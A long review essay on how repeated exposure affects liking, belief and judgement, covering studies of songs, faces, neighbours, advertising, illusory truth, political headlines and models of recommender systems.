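Suppose 300 people try a song and each listens past 30 seconds on 70% of early plays. For reasons unrelated to repetition, 100 of them come to like it more and reach 80%, 100 stay the same, and 100 lose interest and drop to 60%. The average across all 300 is still 70%. But if the last group stops playing the song before the fortieth play, the remaining 200 average 75%, and the records show a rise of five points, several times the rise in the fitted curve.

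Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that their users are mostly fans. They accepted this because a longer study period would have given people more chance to hear the songs elsewhere or forget them between plays. The way people start a song may also change over time. A fan might first let the whole album play, skipping some tracks, and later pick out the ones she likes, which would raise the share of completed plays without making her like any track more. The decline may also have other causes, since later plays came later in the winter, when newer albums were competing for attention.

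A randomized trial could remove most of these problems. The service would choose a set of new songs and randomly assign each one to appear zero, three, ten or thirty times in a listener's recommendations. It would then stop recommending them and see which ones listeners looked for on their own. Researchers should compare the songs by how many times the service was assigned to recommend them, not by how many times people played them, because a listener's taste affects what they play. Asking listeners to rate the songs would also help separate liking from wanting.

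*Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations* (2020) describes a similar but smaller experiment, in which people received repeated recommendations of new songs for six weeks. A month after it ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had gone back to any of the songs. That is a better test of acquired liking than a rating given right after the last play.

### Hearing more in the same song

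A listener may hear the same recording differently from one play to the next. Someone who knows a song can anticipate the chorus, notice when the second verse departs from the first, and follow a bass line she missed before. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that people come to like real music partly because they learn its larger structure, and get bored when they have nothing left to learn. This explanation is the two-factor theory with a more specific account of what listeners learn.

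A person's memory of a tune can also change without another hearing. In *Memory and the Experience of Hearing Music*, Dowling describes how memory for a musical phrase changes in kind as well as amount during the first few minutes, with different features early and late.

Researchers can't easily observe this learning from the beginning, because adults already know how most music in their culture works. In *Learning and liking an artificial musical system*, Loui and Wessel (2008) avoided this problem by composing melodies with their own grammar in the Bohlen-Pierce scale, which is very different from Western scales. PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research* describes a later study of unfamiliar music by Loui and others. Prediction errors, the gaps between what a listener expects to hear and what comes next, had a greater effect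 on how much people liked a melody if they had heard it more often. This makes sense if a surprise matters only to someone who has learned what to expect. The results were similar for Chinese and American listeners.

The Swedish experiment gives less support to the idea that listeners come to like music by discovering its structure. If they did, the extracts should have seemed less odd with repetition, and the complex pieces should have gained most. Liking rose over 28 hearings, but ratings of how odd or dull the extracts were did not change reliably. One-word ratings may be too crude to pick up what people notice, or people may come to like a piece without hearing anything new in it.

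Having heard similar music before the experiment predicted liking slightly better than the number of hearings did. This may be because knowing a style makes its pieces easier to follow, or because people listen to styles they enjoy. Repetition may have almost no effect on liking for very strange music. Chmiel and Schubert note in *Emptying rooms* that in the few studies of extreme music, ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale on later hearings.

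### Songs that people keep for years

People still enjoy songs they have known since they were teenagers, which is puzzling if liking peaks after a dozen plays. Sguerra and colleagues ran the same analysis on 30 classic rock albums at least 25 years old, including *Nevermind* and *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Interest declined slowly from the start, and the fitted peak came at about minus 32 plays. That figure has no literal meaning, but it suggests that most of these listeners had passed their peak interest before the streaming data began.

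They were not necessarily giving the songs up. Someone who plays a 30-year-old song often enough to appear in such data presumably still likes it, and a dip during two months of heavy playing may be satiation that would fade with a rest. Sguerra and colleagues also cite Benson and others, who found that the gaps between plays of a song tend to grow and interpreted this as increasing boredom. Longer gaps would also give satiation time to fade, which may be how a song stays a favourite for decades.

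The streaming records can't show how often people keep liking a song after many plays. People who loved *Nevermind* in 1991 and were sick of it by 1993 don't play it forty times in two months, so they are missing from the data. To estimate how many songs people keep liking, researchers would have to follow listeners from their first hearing and count the songs they abandoned.

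## Faces and people: photographs, neighbours and classmates

A recording is the same each time it is played, but neighbours who meet often also talk, help and annoy each other, and any of this can change how much they like each other. Photographs avoid this problem because the person in the picture can't respond.

### Photographs and voices of strangers

Zajonc's yearbook photographs gave the least consistent of his results, and later experiments with faces also conflict. Zebrowitz, White and Wieneke (2008), in *Mere Exposure and Racial Prejudice*, showed white participants faces of their own race or another race. Seeing other-race faces increased their liking for people of that race whom they had not seen before. Smith (2007) reports experiments in which white participants who saw masked white faces then had more negative attitudes to Black people than those who saw no faces. If both findings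 hold, repetition can reduce or increase prejudice depending on whose faces people see most, but the second finding relies on masked presentation, which has a poor record.

How people learn to look at faces may matter more than how many they see. Brown Alumni Magazine's *Familiarity Breeds a Lack of Contempt* (2009) describes an experiment in which people trained with portraits for ten hours. Some learned to tell individual African Americans apart, while others sorted faces by race. The first group scored more favourably on a later test of racial attitudes. Tarr, one of the researchers, cautions that a single study doesn't prove that such training can significantly reduce bias.

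The most thorough recent attempt to find a mere exposure effect with faces failed. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) wanted to help people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and fellow residents before they moved. In *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, they first tested whether repetition increases liking in people aged 65 to 85 and, for comparison, 18 to 35. Participants in four online experiments classified each of 24 neutral faces as male or female. Five to ten minutes later, they saw these faces and 24 new ones, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like each person.

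| Experiment | People | Length of each exposure | Exposures per old face | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92 | 0.1 seconds | 3, 5 or 7 | 79 |
| 2 | 95 | 0.5 seconds | 3, 5 or 7 | 48 |
| 3 | 96 | 1 second | 3, 5 or 7 | 33 |
| 4 | 96 | 1 second | 1 or 3 | 16 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the first experiment, the results were 79 times as likely if repetition made no difference as if it made one. By convention, anything above 3 is substantial evidence. The factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts, so these results are stronger evidence against an effect like Bornstein's average than against a very small one. The evidence was weak among the younger adults in the third experiment, where the factor was only 1.8. Chow's team did not preregister their analysis, but this is less worrying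 because they reported the opposite of what they had hoped to find.

The procedure could detect other differences, since both age groups rated younger faces higher than older ones. The small number of exposures isn't a good explanation either. Seven exposures should produce nearly two-thirds of the rise Zajonc found after 25, based on a logarithmic line through his averages for photographs.

Chow and colleagues suggest several other explanations. People may be reluctant to say that they like one stranger's face more than another's, and so give them all similar ratings. As Young (2022) notes in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, they probably wouldn't feel the same reluctance about a song. Another possible explanation is that most participants noticed the faces repeating, although other studies have found the effect in older adults who recognised what they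 had seen. The researchers doubt that testing people online was to blame, since most participants got the sex of the faces right. They also suggest a possible "decline effect", in which a finding shrinks or disappears as more researchers test it. The term describes a pattern but doesn't explain it, and publication bias in the early studies could be the cause.

Sorting faces by sex may also have contributed. The task took about three minutes and was closer to the race-sorting task in the training experiment than to learning to tell individuals apart. Repeating the experiment with people who have to learn a name for each face would test this.

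Yarimizu, Nakamura and colleagues (2019), in *Cultural Differences in the Generalization of the Mere Exposure Effect*, showed Asian participants Asian faces from different angles, then asked how much they liked the same faces from the front. Seeing a face turned 45 degrees increased liking more than seeing it from the front did. This is puzzling because, if liking came from ease of processing, the front view should have increased it most.

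Results for voices have been no more consistent. *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices* reports a study in which 238 students heard strangers speak sentences. The students preferred voices they had heard eight times to new ones, but preferred new voices to those they had heard two or five times. The researchers call this pattern an inverted U, but liking that falls and then rises forms an upright U. They suggest that a voice can be familiar enough to seem odd but not familiar enough to be pleasant. Reduced wariness and growing ease should both increase liking from the first repetition, so neither theory explains the dip. A second study, with 88 students and single words, produced too little data to support a conclusion.

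Longer intervals between exposures may help. Moreland and Zajonc showed 128 students a photograph of a male student once a week for four weeks. Half saw the same man every time and half saw a different man each week. Those who saw the same man found him more likeable and thought he shared more of their values. Analysis suggested that they thought he shared their values mostly because they liked him, so people may assume that someone they like resembles them.

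### Seeing someone without talking to them

In 1967, a student attended a speech class at Oregon State University for two months inside a big black bag, with only his bare feet showing. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly. This is poor evidence that familiarity alone made them friendly, because they may also have found him entertaining.

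Richard Moreland and Scott Beach (1992) ran a more careful version, in which four women attended 0, 5, 10 or 15 sessions of a university course without interacting with the other students. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the class had more than 100 students, who looked at photographs of the women at the end of term. Attendance had little or no effect on whether students recognised a woman, but they liked her more, and thought her more similar to themselves, if she had attended more often. As with Cutting's Impressionist slides, liking could grow without much memory of the exposure.

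The study's weakness is that it used only four women. As Save My Exams points out, each had just one level of attendance, so the woman who came 15 times may have been the most attractive to start with. The women were similar in appearance and age, according to Lumen Learning's *Relationships*, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Even if attendance made no difference, the women's ratings would match the order of their attendance by chance one time in 24. Having more students rate the same four women wouldn't lower that chance. A repeat of the study should use more women and vary who attends most often from one class to the next, as Zajonc did with his Turkish words.

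### Neighbours by choice and by chance

Leon Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back (1950) asked residents of student housing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which people they saw most often socially. Residents named 41% of their next-door neighbours, 22% of the people two doors away and 10% of those at the opposite end of the corridor. People who lived near a staircase had more friends on other floors, though they presumably hadn't chosen their homes for that reason.

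Distance is an unusually good predictor here because residents had little choice of apartment. Where people choose their neighbours, the same figures could reflect existing friendships. Suppose that 15% of all pairs of pupils in a class are friends, and that pupils pick their own seats so that half of all neighbours are already friends. Friendship would be more than three times as common among neighbours as among all pairs, even if sitting together had no effect. If a teacher draws the seats by lot, about 15% of neighbours will be friends at the start, and any later difference between neighbours and other pairs, beyond chance, must be due to the seating.

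Segal (1974) studied police trainees whose academy assigned rooms and seats in alphabetical order. The trainees tended to make friends with people whose surnames were close to theirs in the alphabet. They hadn't chosen their neighbours, but surnames can reflect ethnic background, so neighbours such as an O'Brien and an O'Connor may have had more in common than two trainees paired at random.

Mitja Back, Stefan Schmukle and Boris Egloff (2008) randomly assigned seats to first-year psychology students at an introductory session. A year later, the students were closer friends with people who had sat beside them or in the same row. The session was short, so the seats probably mattered by determining who spoke to whom first.

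In the largest test, Julia Rohrer, Tamás Keller and Felix Elwert (2021) randomised the seating charts of 182 Hungarian school classes, with 2,966 pupils, for a term. Sitting side by side raised the chance that two pupils would name each other as friends from 15% to 22%. The increase was larger for similar pupils, mainly because boys rarely became friends with girls.

This is strong evidence that proximity creates friendships, but not that mere exposure does. The pupils already saw everyone in their class every day. If the benefit of each further exposure shrinks as quickly as Zajonc's curve implies, seeing a familiar face from a closer seat for a term should add almost nothing. Whispering, borrowing pens and working on the same exercises are more likely causes.

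### Whether knowing more means liking less

People also learn about someone by talking to them, and Michael Norton, Jeana Frost and Dan Ariely (2007) argued that learning more tends to reduce liking. On their account, people assume that a stranger is much like themselves, and each new fact is a chance to discover a difference. Once they notice one, they interpret later facts as further differences.

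In one experiment, 76 people on the MIT campus read four, six, eight or ten traits drawn at random from a list that included "bright", "polite" and "boring". The more traits they read, the less they expected to like the person (r = −0.23). The estimate is rough, and the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.43 to nearly zero. In another study, members of a dating website who had been on a date liked their partner less than other members expected to like someone they were about to meet.

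Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011), in *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction*, objected that people learn about each other by looking for things in common and telling stories, not from random lists. Hearing that someone felt nervous at her first campus party makes a different impression from reading the word "introverted". The dating study also had a sampling problem, because it recruited people who had returned to the website after their date, and someone whose date went well had less reason to go back.

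Reis's team then had pairs of same-sex strangers interact for different amounts of time. In two experiments, the longer a pair interacted, the more they liked each other. The experimenters set the length of the conversations, so liking can't have caused people to talk longer. Mediation analyses suggested three routes to liking: people felt the other person responded to them, they grew more comfortable, and they felt they knew the person better. These analyses are weaker evidence than the main result, for the same reasons as in Mrkva and Van Boven's study of salience.

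Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025), in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, repeated several of Norton's experiments with 801 American students. Their study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. As in the original, most people (80%) expected to like someone more if they knew more about them. But the number of traits they read had almost no relation to liking (r = −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.04). People did like someone with four traits more than someone with eight, but no other comparison between numbers of traits showed a reliable difference.

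The replication also gave no evidence that noticing one difference makes people see others. Students who thought the first trait didn't describe them saw the person as more similar to themselves by the fifth trait, and liked the person about one point more on a ten-point scale. Part of that rise is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected students whose first trait was a poor match.

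FORRT's *Less is more*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". That is fair to the experiments as a whole, but the claim that made the original paper famous did not hold up. The editor's assessment, *Revisiting 'less is more'* (Yamada, 2025), also finds little evidence that more information inevitably reduces liking. The replication doesn't show that Reis is right either. Reading more traits made no consistent difference to liking, whereas talking for longer increased it, so conversation probably helps through more than the facts people learn.

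### Enemies next door

Ebbesen, Kjos and Konečni (1976) asked residents of a Californian housing complex whom they liked and disliked, and found that both friends and enemies tended to live nearby. People seldom quarrel about noise or parking with someone who lives several streets away. Repeated exposure could make an existing dislike worse, as it sometimes does with unpleasant pictures, but a neighbour who plays loud music every night gives people a new reason to dislike him each time.

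Proximity therefore gives people more opportunities for good and bad experiences. Reis and colleagues argue that friendships usually outnumber feuds because politeness and the search for common interests help make most encounters mildly pleasant. On that view, a neighbour's face comes to be associated with pleasant conversations, which is closer to evaluative conditioning than to mere exposure. This also explains why cooperation between hostile groups tends to reduce prejudice, while contact that confirms people's suspicions can increase it.

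Neighbours and classmates may also like each other because of what they have in common. Neighbours often have similar incomes or children of the same age, and classmates share teachers and homework. UC Santa Barbara describes a study by Jacob Kirksey and Michael Gottfried in which having classmates from previous years increased students' comfort at school, and attributes this to "mere exposure". But old classmates have also played together and know each other's jokes, so this explanation assumes that exposure alone caused the effect, which the study would need to show. The finding also concerns comfort, which is different from liking.

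Familiarity may reduce sexual attraction. Reis's team cite evidence that people who grow up together tend to feel less sexual attraction to each other, perhaps because evolution has favoured avoiding incest. They also cite evidence that sexual arousal depends partly on novelty. If so, years spent together could make two people closer friends but less likely to fall in love.

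## Repeated advertisements, names and claims

An advertiser can repeat exactly the same message to everyone. The message usually contains a claim or an argument as well as a name, so repetition can change whether people like the name, whether they believe the claim and how convincing they find the argument. These changes don't always occur together, and any of them can occur without people buying the product.

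### How an argument wears in and wears out

In advertising, "wear-in" is the phase in which repeating an advertisement makes it more effective, and "wear-out" is the later phase in which repetition makes it less effective. Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, tested the explanation that the first few repetitions give listeners more chance to think an argument through and see its force. Further repetition, in this account, makes listeners feel bored or pushed, and they start to look for objections.

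In the first experiment, people heard a message one, three or five times in a row, or not at all, then said how far they agreed with it and listed the arguments they could remember. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a university's summary of the research, describes a second experiment in which 193 students in language-laboratory cubicles listened over headphones to an argument for spending more on their university. Half heard that the extra spending would not affect tuition fees, and half heard that fees would rise by $70 a quarter. The students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and had three minutes to write down everything they had thought while listening.

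In both experiments, agreement rose and then fell, whether or not the message suited the listeners. Objections fell and then rose, while irrelevant thoughts became steadily more common. The number of arguments people remembered had almost no relation to how much they agreed, so memorising the arguments doesn't seem to have persuaded them.

The lists of thoughts are weaker evidence than the ratings. A student who has already decided against higher fees may write down objections to justify her answer, in which case the objections didn't cause the disagreement. The experiments also compared only one, three and five hearings, so the peak could lie anywhere between one and five. Few people outside a laboratory hear the same speech five times in a row, so some of the irritation may have been with the experiment.

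Repetition can make people think harder about an argument, but it doesn't always. In a later experiment, in 1989, Cacioppo and Petty played students a strong or a weak case for compulsory final-year examinations. The strong case was only slightly more persuasive than the weak one after one hearing but clearly more persuasive after three, which suggests that repetition helped students tell good arguments from bad. In 2001, Garcia-Marques and Mackie found the reverse with a message against new controls on acid rain. Students who heard it once found the strong version more convincing than the weak one, but those who heard it more than once found them equally convincing.

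Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*, suspected that the students had cared about their own examinations but not about acid rain. They played the examination message once or three times. Some students believed that the message came from a faculty committee and concerned a change their university was considering. Others believed that high-school students had written it for a psychology experiment. Repetition widened the gap between strong and weak arguments in the first group and narrowed it in the second.

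The analysis included only 85 students, about 11 in each of eight conditions, and the narrowing in the second group was borderline when tested alone (p = .06). A faculty committee also has more authority than a group of teenagers, so the importance of the issue was not the only difference. But a second experiment, which varied importance and repetition in other ways, again found that repetition made people less critical of a message about something that mattered little to them. Most advertisements are about such things, so repetition may help a weak argument for a toothpaste but not one for higher fees.

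### How many exposures are too many

Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, pooled experiments to find the number of exposures at which people respond best to an advertisement. Attitudes were most favourable at about ten exposures, which is close to the ten to twenty at which liking usually peaked in Bornstein's review of simpler material. Recall rose in a straight line and did not level off before the eighth exposure. Eight is only a lower limit, so it doesn't show that people keep learning an advertisement after they begin to tire of it.

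Very heavy repetition can also reduce recall. Craig (1976), in *Advertising wearout*, reproduced this decline in the laboratory by repeating print advertisements many times. The decline disappeared in a second experiment that controlled for inattention and for people's resistance to so much repetition. People then remembered the brand names in the most repeated advertisements at least as well as those in the others. This suggests that people forget a worn-out advertisement because they stop looking at it or resent it, and that repetition itself doesn't damage the memory.

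The peak also depends on the advertisement. Cox and Cox (1988), in *What Does Familiarity Breed?*, found that having seen an advertisement before made people like it more if it was complex, but not if it was simple. This matches the laboratory results for drawings and fits two-factor theory.

Repeated advertising can lose its effect sooner for unknown brands than for famous ones. This is surprising because, if the gain from each exposure shrinks as a thing becomes familiar, an unknown brand should have the most to gain from repetition. In *Brand Familiarity and Advertising Repetition Effects*, Campbell and Keller (2003) attributed the same advertisements to either a known or an unknown brand in two experiments, one with television and one with the internet. Repetition became less effective sooner for the unknown brand. Since the advertisements were the same, their quality can't explain the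 difference.

Campbell and Keller attribute the decline to people starting to question the advertiser's tactics. Someone who sees the same advertisement from an unknown company for the fifth time may wonder why it is trying so hard, whereas she expects a famous company to advertise often. Such negative thoughts increased with repetition, particularly for the unknown brand, and seemed to account for part of the decline. However, other research has found that banner advertisements for familiar brands wear out quickly, while those for unfamiliar brands need several exposures before they have much effect. People may give a banner too little attention to become suspicious of the advertiser.

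### Advertisements that people barely notice

An advertisement at the edge of people's attention might escape wear-out, because they can hardly argue with something they haven't read. In *Preattentive Mere Exposure Effects*, Chris Janiszewski (1993) found that people came to think better of brand names and packages they had seen without trying to take them in, even when they couldn't remember seeing them. Stafford and Grimes found a similar effect when they put brand logos in the corner of lecture slides.

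Xiang Fang, Surendra Singh and Rohini Ahluwalia (2007) tested the idea on banner advertisements, which few people click on. Students read an article on a screen while banners appeared above it. Those who had seen a banner more often viewed it more favourably, with no sign of wear-out after 20 exposures. In Schmidt and Eisend's pooled data, attitudes peak at 10 exposures. The banner result resembles the steady rise in liking for overheard music.

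These results give advertisers a reason not to judge a banner by clicks alone. But they concern attitudes, and in Fang's experiment the attitude was toward the banner itself. A reader can come to like a banner without thinking better of the bank that paid for it or opening an account there.

### From ratings to sales

Researchers usually express the effect of advertising on sales as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that results from a 1% change in advertising. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated it for 288 brands in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*. The elasticities were much smaller than those in earlier research, and a sizeable share were negative or not statistically distinguishable from zero. Shapiro and colleagues report that neither a lack of data nor measurement error explains these results.

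They also calculated that the last dollar spent on television advertising lost money for more than 80% of the brands, and that only a third of the brands made a profit on their television advertising as a whole. So at least 13% of the brands profited from it overall but would have earned more by doing less of it, which is what one would expect if the early exposures produce most of the effect.

An advertisement can raise sales and still lose money. Suppose a brand sells $100 million worth of goods a year, spends $2 million on television, and keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales before paying for advertising. If its advertising elasticity is 0.02, spending 1% more on television costs $20,000 and raises sales by 0.02%, or $20,000. The company keeps only $6,000 of that, so it loses $14,000. The elasticity would have to be about 0.067, more than three times as high, for the extra advertising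 to break even.

Small effects on sales are consistent with the experiments in which exposure clearly changes attitudes. Suppose that 1,000 people buy washing powder each week, and 300 of them buy the advertised brand. Of the 1,000, 900 choose by habit, price or what is in stock. The other 100 are undecided between this brand and a rival, and half of them have seen the advertisement. If it raises the share of these 50 people who choose the brand from 50% to 60%, which is about the preference that students showed for the logos in the lectures, the brand gains five customers. Its sales rise by only 1.7%, although the change in preference would look impressive in a laboratory.

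The actual gain may be smaller still. Shoppers have already seen a well-known brand hundreds of times, and Zajonc's curve implies that a few more exposures will barely increase their liking for it. Rivals advertise too, and in Mrkva and Van Boven's experiments liking depended most on how often people saw an item compared with the others. If every brand doubles its advertising, each could end up about as well liked as before. Liking may also fade between the advertisement and the shopping trip.

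Companies advertise most when and where they expect to sell, so ordinary sales records can mislead about the effect of advertising. Field experiments avoid this problem. Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, randomised which internet users saw certain advertisements and when, then recorded purchases. People were more likely to buy a product if its earlier advertisements were spread out rather than bunched together. This held even when spreading them out put some of them further from the moment of purchase, which should have weakened their effect if people simply respond to whatever they saw last.

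The advertisements in Sahni's trials raised purchases, and part of the increase carried over to later occasions. This is compatible with the poor returns on television advertising, because an advertisement can make people more likely to buy without earning back its cost. The benefit of spacing could come from memory rather than liking, since spaced repetition helps people remember almost anything. Someone may order from a company because its name comes to mind when they need it. Sahni measured purchases, which don't show whether a customer likes the brand or merely remembers it.

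More recent evidence also points to modest effects. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) pooled earlier estimates using newer statistical methods and found a lower average effectiveness for advertising than the figure researchers had been using. They also report that effectiveness has increased and that internet advertising has the highest elasticity of any medium. The internet figure may be too high, because online advertisers can target people who are already about to buy. Unless a study randomises who sees the advertisement, some of those purchases will be wrongly attributed to it.

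### Claims that seem truer the second time

Advertisements also make factual claims, and people tend to judge a claim truer if they have met it before. This is called the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. They gave students a list of 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. One statement was that basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925. Some statements were true and some false, but the students were unlikely to know which. Twenty appeared on all three lists, and the other forty on each list were new.

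Students rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each statement was true. The average for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while the average for new statements stayed about the same. The students therefore had not simply become more trusting of the lists over the month.

The usual explanation is processing fluency. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and people treat this ease as a sign that it is true. That is often reasonable, since people hear true things from many sources, but it goes wrong when the repetitions all come from one source. The students in Hasher's study had no new evidence about basketball the second time, only the same claim from the same experimenters. Warning people may not prevent the effect. In a 1979 study, people still rated repeated statements as truer after the researchers had told them that repeated statements were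 no more likely to be true than the rest.

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating statements such as "A sari is the name of the short plaid skirt worn by Scots" made them seem truer, even to people who could correctly name the kilt when asked. These people presumably judged the sentence by how easily it read, without checking it against what they knew. Knowledge may still have an effect, since someone may go from being certain that a statement is false to being fairly sure it is false, which is still far from accepting it.

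Belief, like liking, rises fastest over the first few repetitions. In Hasher's data, the first repetition added 0.4 points and the second 0.1. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts, with the largest increase at the second encounter. They did not find the wear-out that Cacioppo and Petty found. The difference may be due to the material, since people have little motive to object to trivia, while a student who hears for the fifth time that her fees should rise has good reason to object.

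### Belief, liking and moral judgement

Fluency can raise both belief and liking, but people can believe a statement more without liking anything more. The illusory truth effect is therefore not just mere exposure applied to sentences. Someone who repeatedly hears that her local river contains sewage may become more certain of it without growing fonder of the river. An advertiser who repeats that a mouthwash kills germs may likewise convince people who still can't stand the taste. Researchers have to ask about both belief and liking to find out which has changed.

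Daniel Effron and Medha Raj (2020) showed participants made-up news headlines, some of them repeatedly. Participants thought it less unethical to publish and share a headline they had already seen than a new one, even when it was clearly labelled as false and they didn't believe it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how likeable participants found the headlines. So neither greater belief nor greater liking seems to explain all of it, though the adjustment depends on how well the ratings measured liking.

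Effron (2022) found the same softening with descriptions of business misconduct and everyday misdeeds. Repetition made people feel less bad about a misdeed, and those who felt less bad judged it less harshly. When he told people to base their judgement on reason and not emotion, the effect disappeared. This looks more like getting used to something unpleasant than acquiring a taste for it.

Raunak Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) then ran the experiment outside the laboratory, texting 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, people rated these acts as less unethical than ones they hadn't read about before, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient. They also thought the repeated headlines were more likely to be true. Repeatedly publicising a scandal may therefore convince people that it happened but make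 them mind it less.

### Names in the news

A newspaper can repeat a politician's name without trying to persuade anyone. In *Headlines win elections*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) tested whether such repetition affects votes. In four preregistered online experiments, people clicked through 40 pages of an invented newspaper from the fictional country of Rifaa. They were asked to follow the prices of five stocks at the bottom of each page, and earned 50 cents if they picked the best performer at the end. Each page also had a picture and a headline that named either Smith or Jones. People were then asked to imagine that Rifaa was electing a leader and to choose between the two.

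The researchers randomised which name appeared often and where each name stood on the ballot, so a general fondness for the name Smith can't explain the results.

| Tone of the news | Voters | Headlines with the frequent name | Votes for the frequent name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral to slightly positive | 88 | 95% | 81.8% |
| Decidedly negative | 89 | 95% | 41.6% |
| Balanced | 144 | 95% | 63.2% |
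| Balanced | 143 | 100% | 69.2% |

The balanced experiments are the best test of mere exposure because the good and bad news should roughly cancel out. In the first experiment, the frequent name also appeared beside more good news, so evaluative conditioning could have added to its lead. In the second, the frequent name got slightly less than half the vote, but the shortfall could be due to chance (p = .11).

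Pfister and colleagues conclude that negative headlines had a weaker influence than positive ones, because the frequent name's 41.6% of the vote after negative headlines is closer to an even split than its 81.8% after positive ones. But an even split may be the wrong baseline. If exposure alone gives the frequent name about 63% of the vote, as in the third experiment, positive headlines added about 19 percentage points and negative headlines took away about 22. On this reading, negative headlines were at least as powerful as positive ones, and exposure offset part of their effect. The four groups saw different headlines and were fairly small, so these differences are rough, but they suggest that bad press can cancel the advantage of being well known.

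The result may reflect reasoning as much as liking. Someone who knows nothing about Smith or Jones except that Smith was in the news almost every day might sensibly guess that Smith is the more important politician. In the last two experiments, people rated the candidate named more often as more active and assertive, and those who saw a bigger difference in activity were slightly more likely to vote for that candidate. Pfister's team never asked how much people liked the candidates, so the votes are not a clean measure of liking.

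The setting also favoured a large effect. One name appeared 38 times and the other twice or not at all, and people voted as soon as they had finished reading. They had no party labels or policies to guide them, and the result did not affect them. The researchers argue that 40 exposures made the test conservative, because liking has often begun to fall by then. But that decline applies more to ratings of liking than to guesses about who is prominent, which should only become firmer with repetition.

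Pfister's team describe a field experiment on Twitter that had a less dramatic outcome. For a month before a real election, some users followed a particular politician and two other political accounts, while others followed only the two accounts. Those who followed the politician came to feel more positive about that politician, but there was no detectable effect on how they voted. Like buyers of washing powder, most voters probably had stronger reasons for their choice than a small change in feeling. Exposure is more likely to matter in contests for posts such as court clerk or school board member, where the ballot may show no party and voters may know only the candidates' names.

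## Trials and simulations of recommenders and AI assistants

A recommender system, the software that picks a user's next song or video, can record what each person has seen or heard and how they responded, then use that record to decide when to repeat something. Newspaper editors print the same headline for every reader and can't tell which readers are tired of it. A chatbot can also reword a suggestion each time it repeats it, which may delay boredom, since people tired of jelly beans more slowly when labels drew attention to the differences between the beans.

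*Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) proposes timing repetition to suit each listener, but tests the idea only on past plays from Deezer's streaming records, which show who played which track, when and for how long. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI products. This shows a commercial motive, but not that any assistant schedules repetition to make users like something.

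### A rule for how recommendations change taste

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned the mere exposure effect into a rule that a computer can simulate. They describe a user's taste as a list of numbers, and each item as a similar list. In a simple case, one number might stand for sport and another for music. To predict a rating, the model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Each time the system shows an item, the user's taste moves part of the way towards it:

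new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a user scores 0 for sport and 1 for music, and the system shows her a video that scores 1 for sport and 0 for music. If γ is 0.1, her taste moves to 0.1 for sport and 0.9 for music. After ten showings it is about 0.65 for sport and 0.35 for music. Each showing shifts her taste less than the one before, but her liking for the video never falls.

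One weakness of the rule is that it lowers her taste for music. Sguerra and colleagues object that someone can come to like the Rolling Stones without liking the Beatles any less. The rule also changes people's taste most when an item is furthest from it, so it predicts that someone who hates sport will warm to it faster than someone who is indifferent. Experiments with disliked pictures usually find the opposite.

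Curmei's team model hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's satisfaction to return to its usual level, with a second rule:

new taste = old taste + h × (baseline − old taste)

Under this rule, what the system shows makes no difference. If both rules apply and the system shows the same video indefinitely, taste settles where the two pulls balance, which is 91% of the way from the baseline to the video when γ is 0.1 and h is 0.01. If the system then stops recommending anything, half of the change disappears after about 69 rounds. A round in the model could last a minute or a day, so the model can't be used to predict how long an acquired taste would last.

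In the simulations, a system that always chose the item with the highest predicted rating ended up recommending the same item repeatedly, and the simulated user's taste converged on it. Another system recommended only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. It beat a standard method on both average rating and variety because it kept moving the user to new tastes. A company that judged its recommender by those two measures alone could therefore choose one designed to change what people like.

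This result is about equations, and Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their rules fit real users. The rules also treat seeing a recommendation and watching the video as the same thing.

### Thirty exposures to one product

Curmei's team cite an experiment in which people saw pictures of invented but plausible products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Attractiveness ratings for the proportions rose by an average of 0.2 points per exposure on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03 points.

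The increase of 0.2 points per exposure is an average over the exposures in that experiment and can't be extrapolated to an arbitrary number of them. At that rate, thirty exposures would add six points, so someone who started at 4 would finish at 10 on a scale from 1 to 7.

One alternative is the rule from the simulations, with 7 as the point towards which liking moves. Another is a curve that peaks, such as

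gain = 0.2n × e^(−n/12)

where n is the number of exposures. This starts to rise at about 0.2 points per exposure and peaks at 12, the play at which interest in new songs peaked in Deezer's records. The table shows the gain after thirty exposures for someone who starts at 4.

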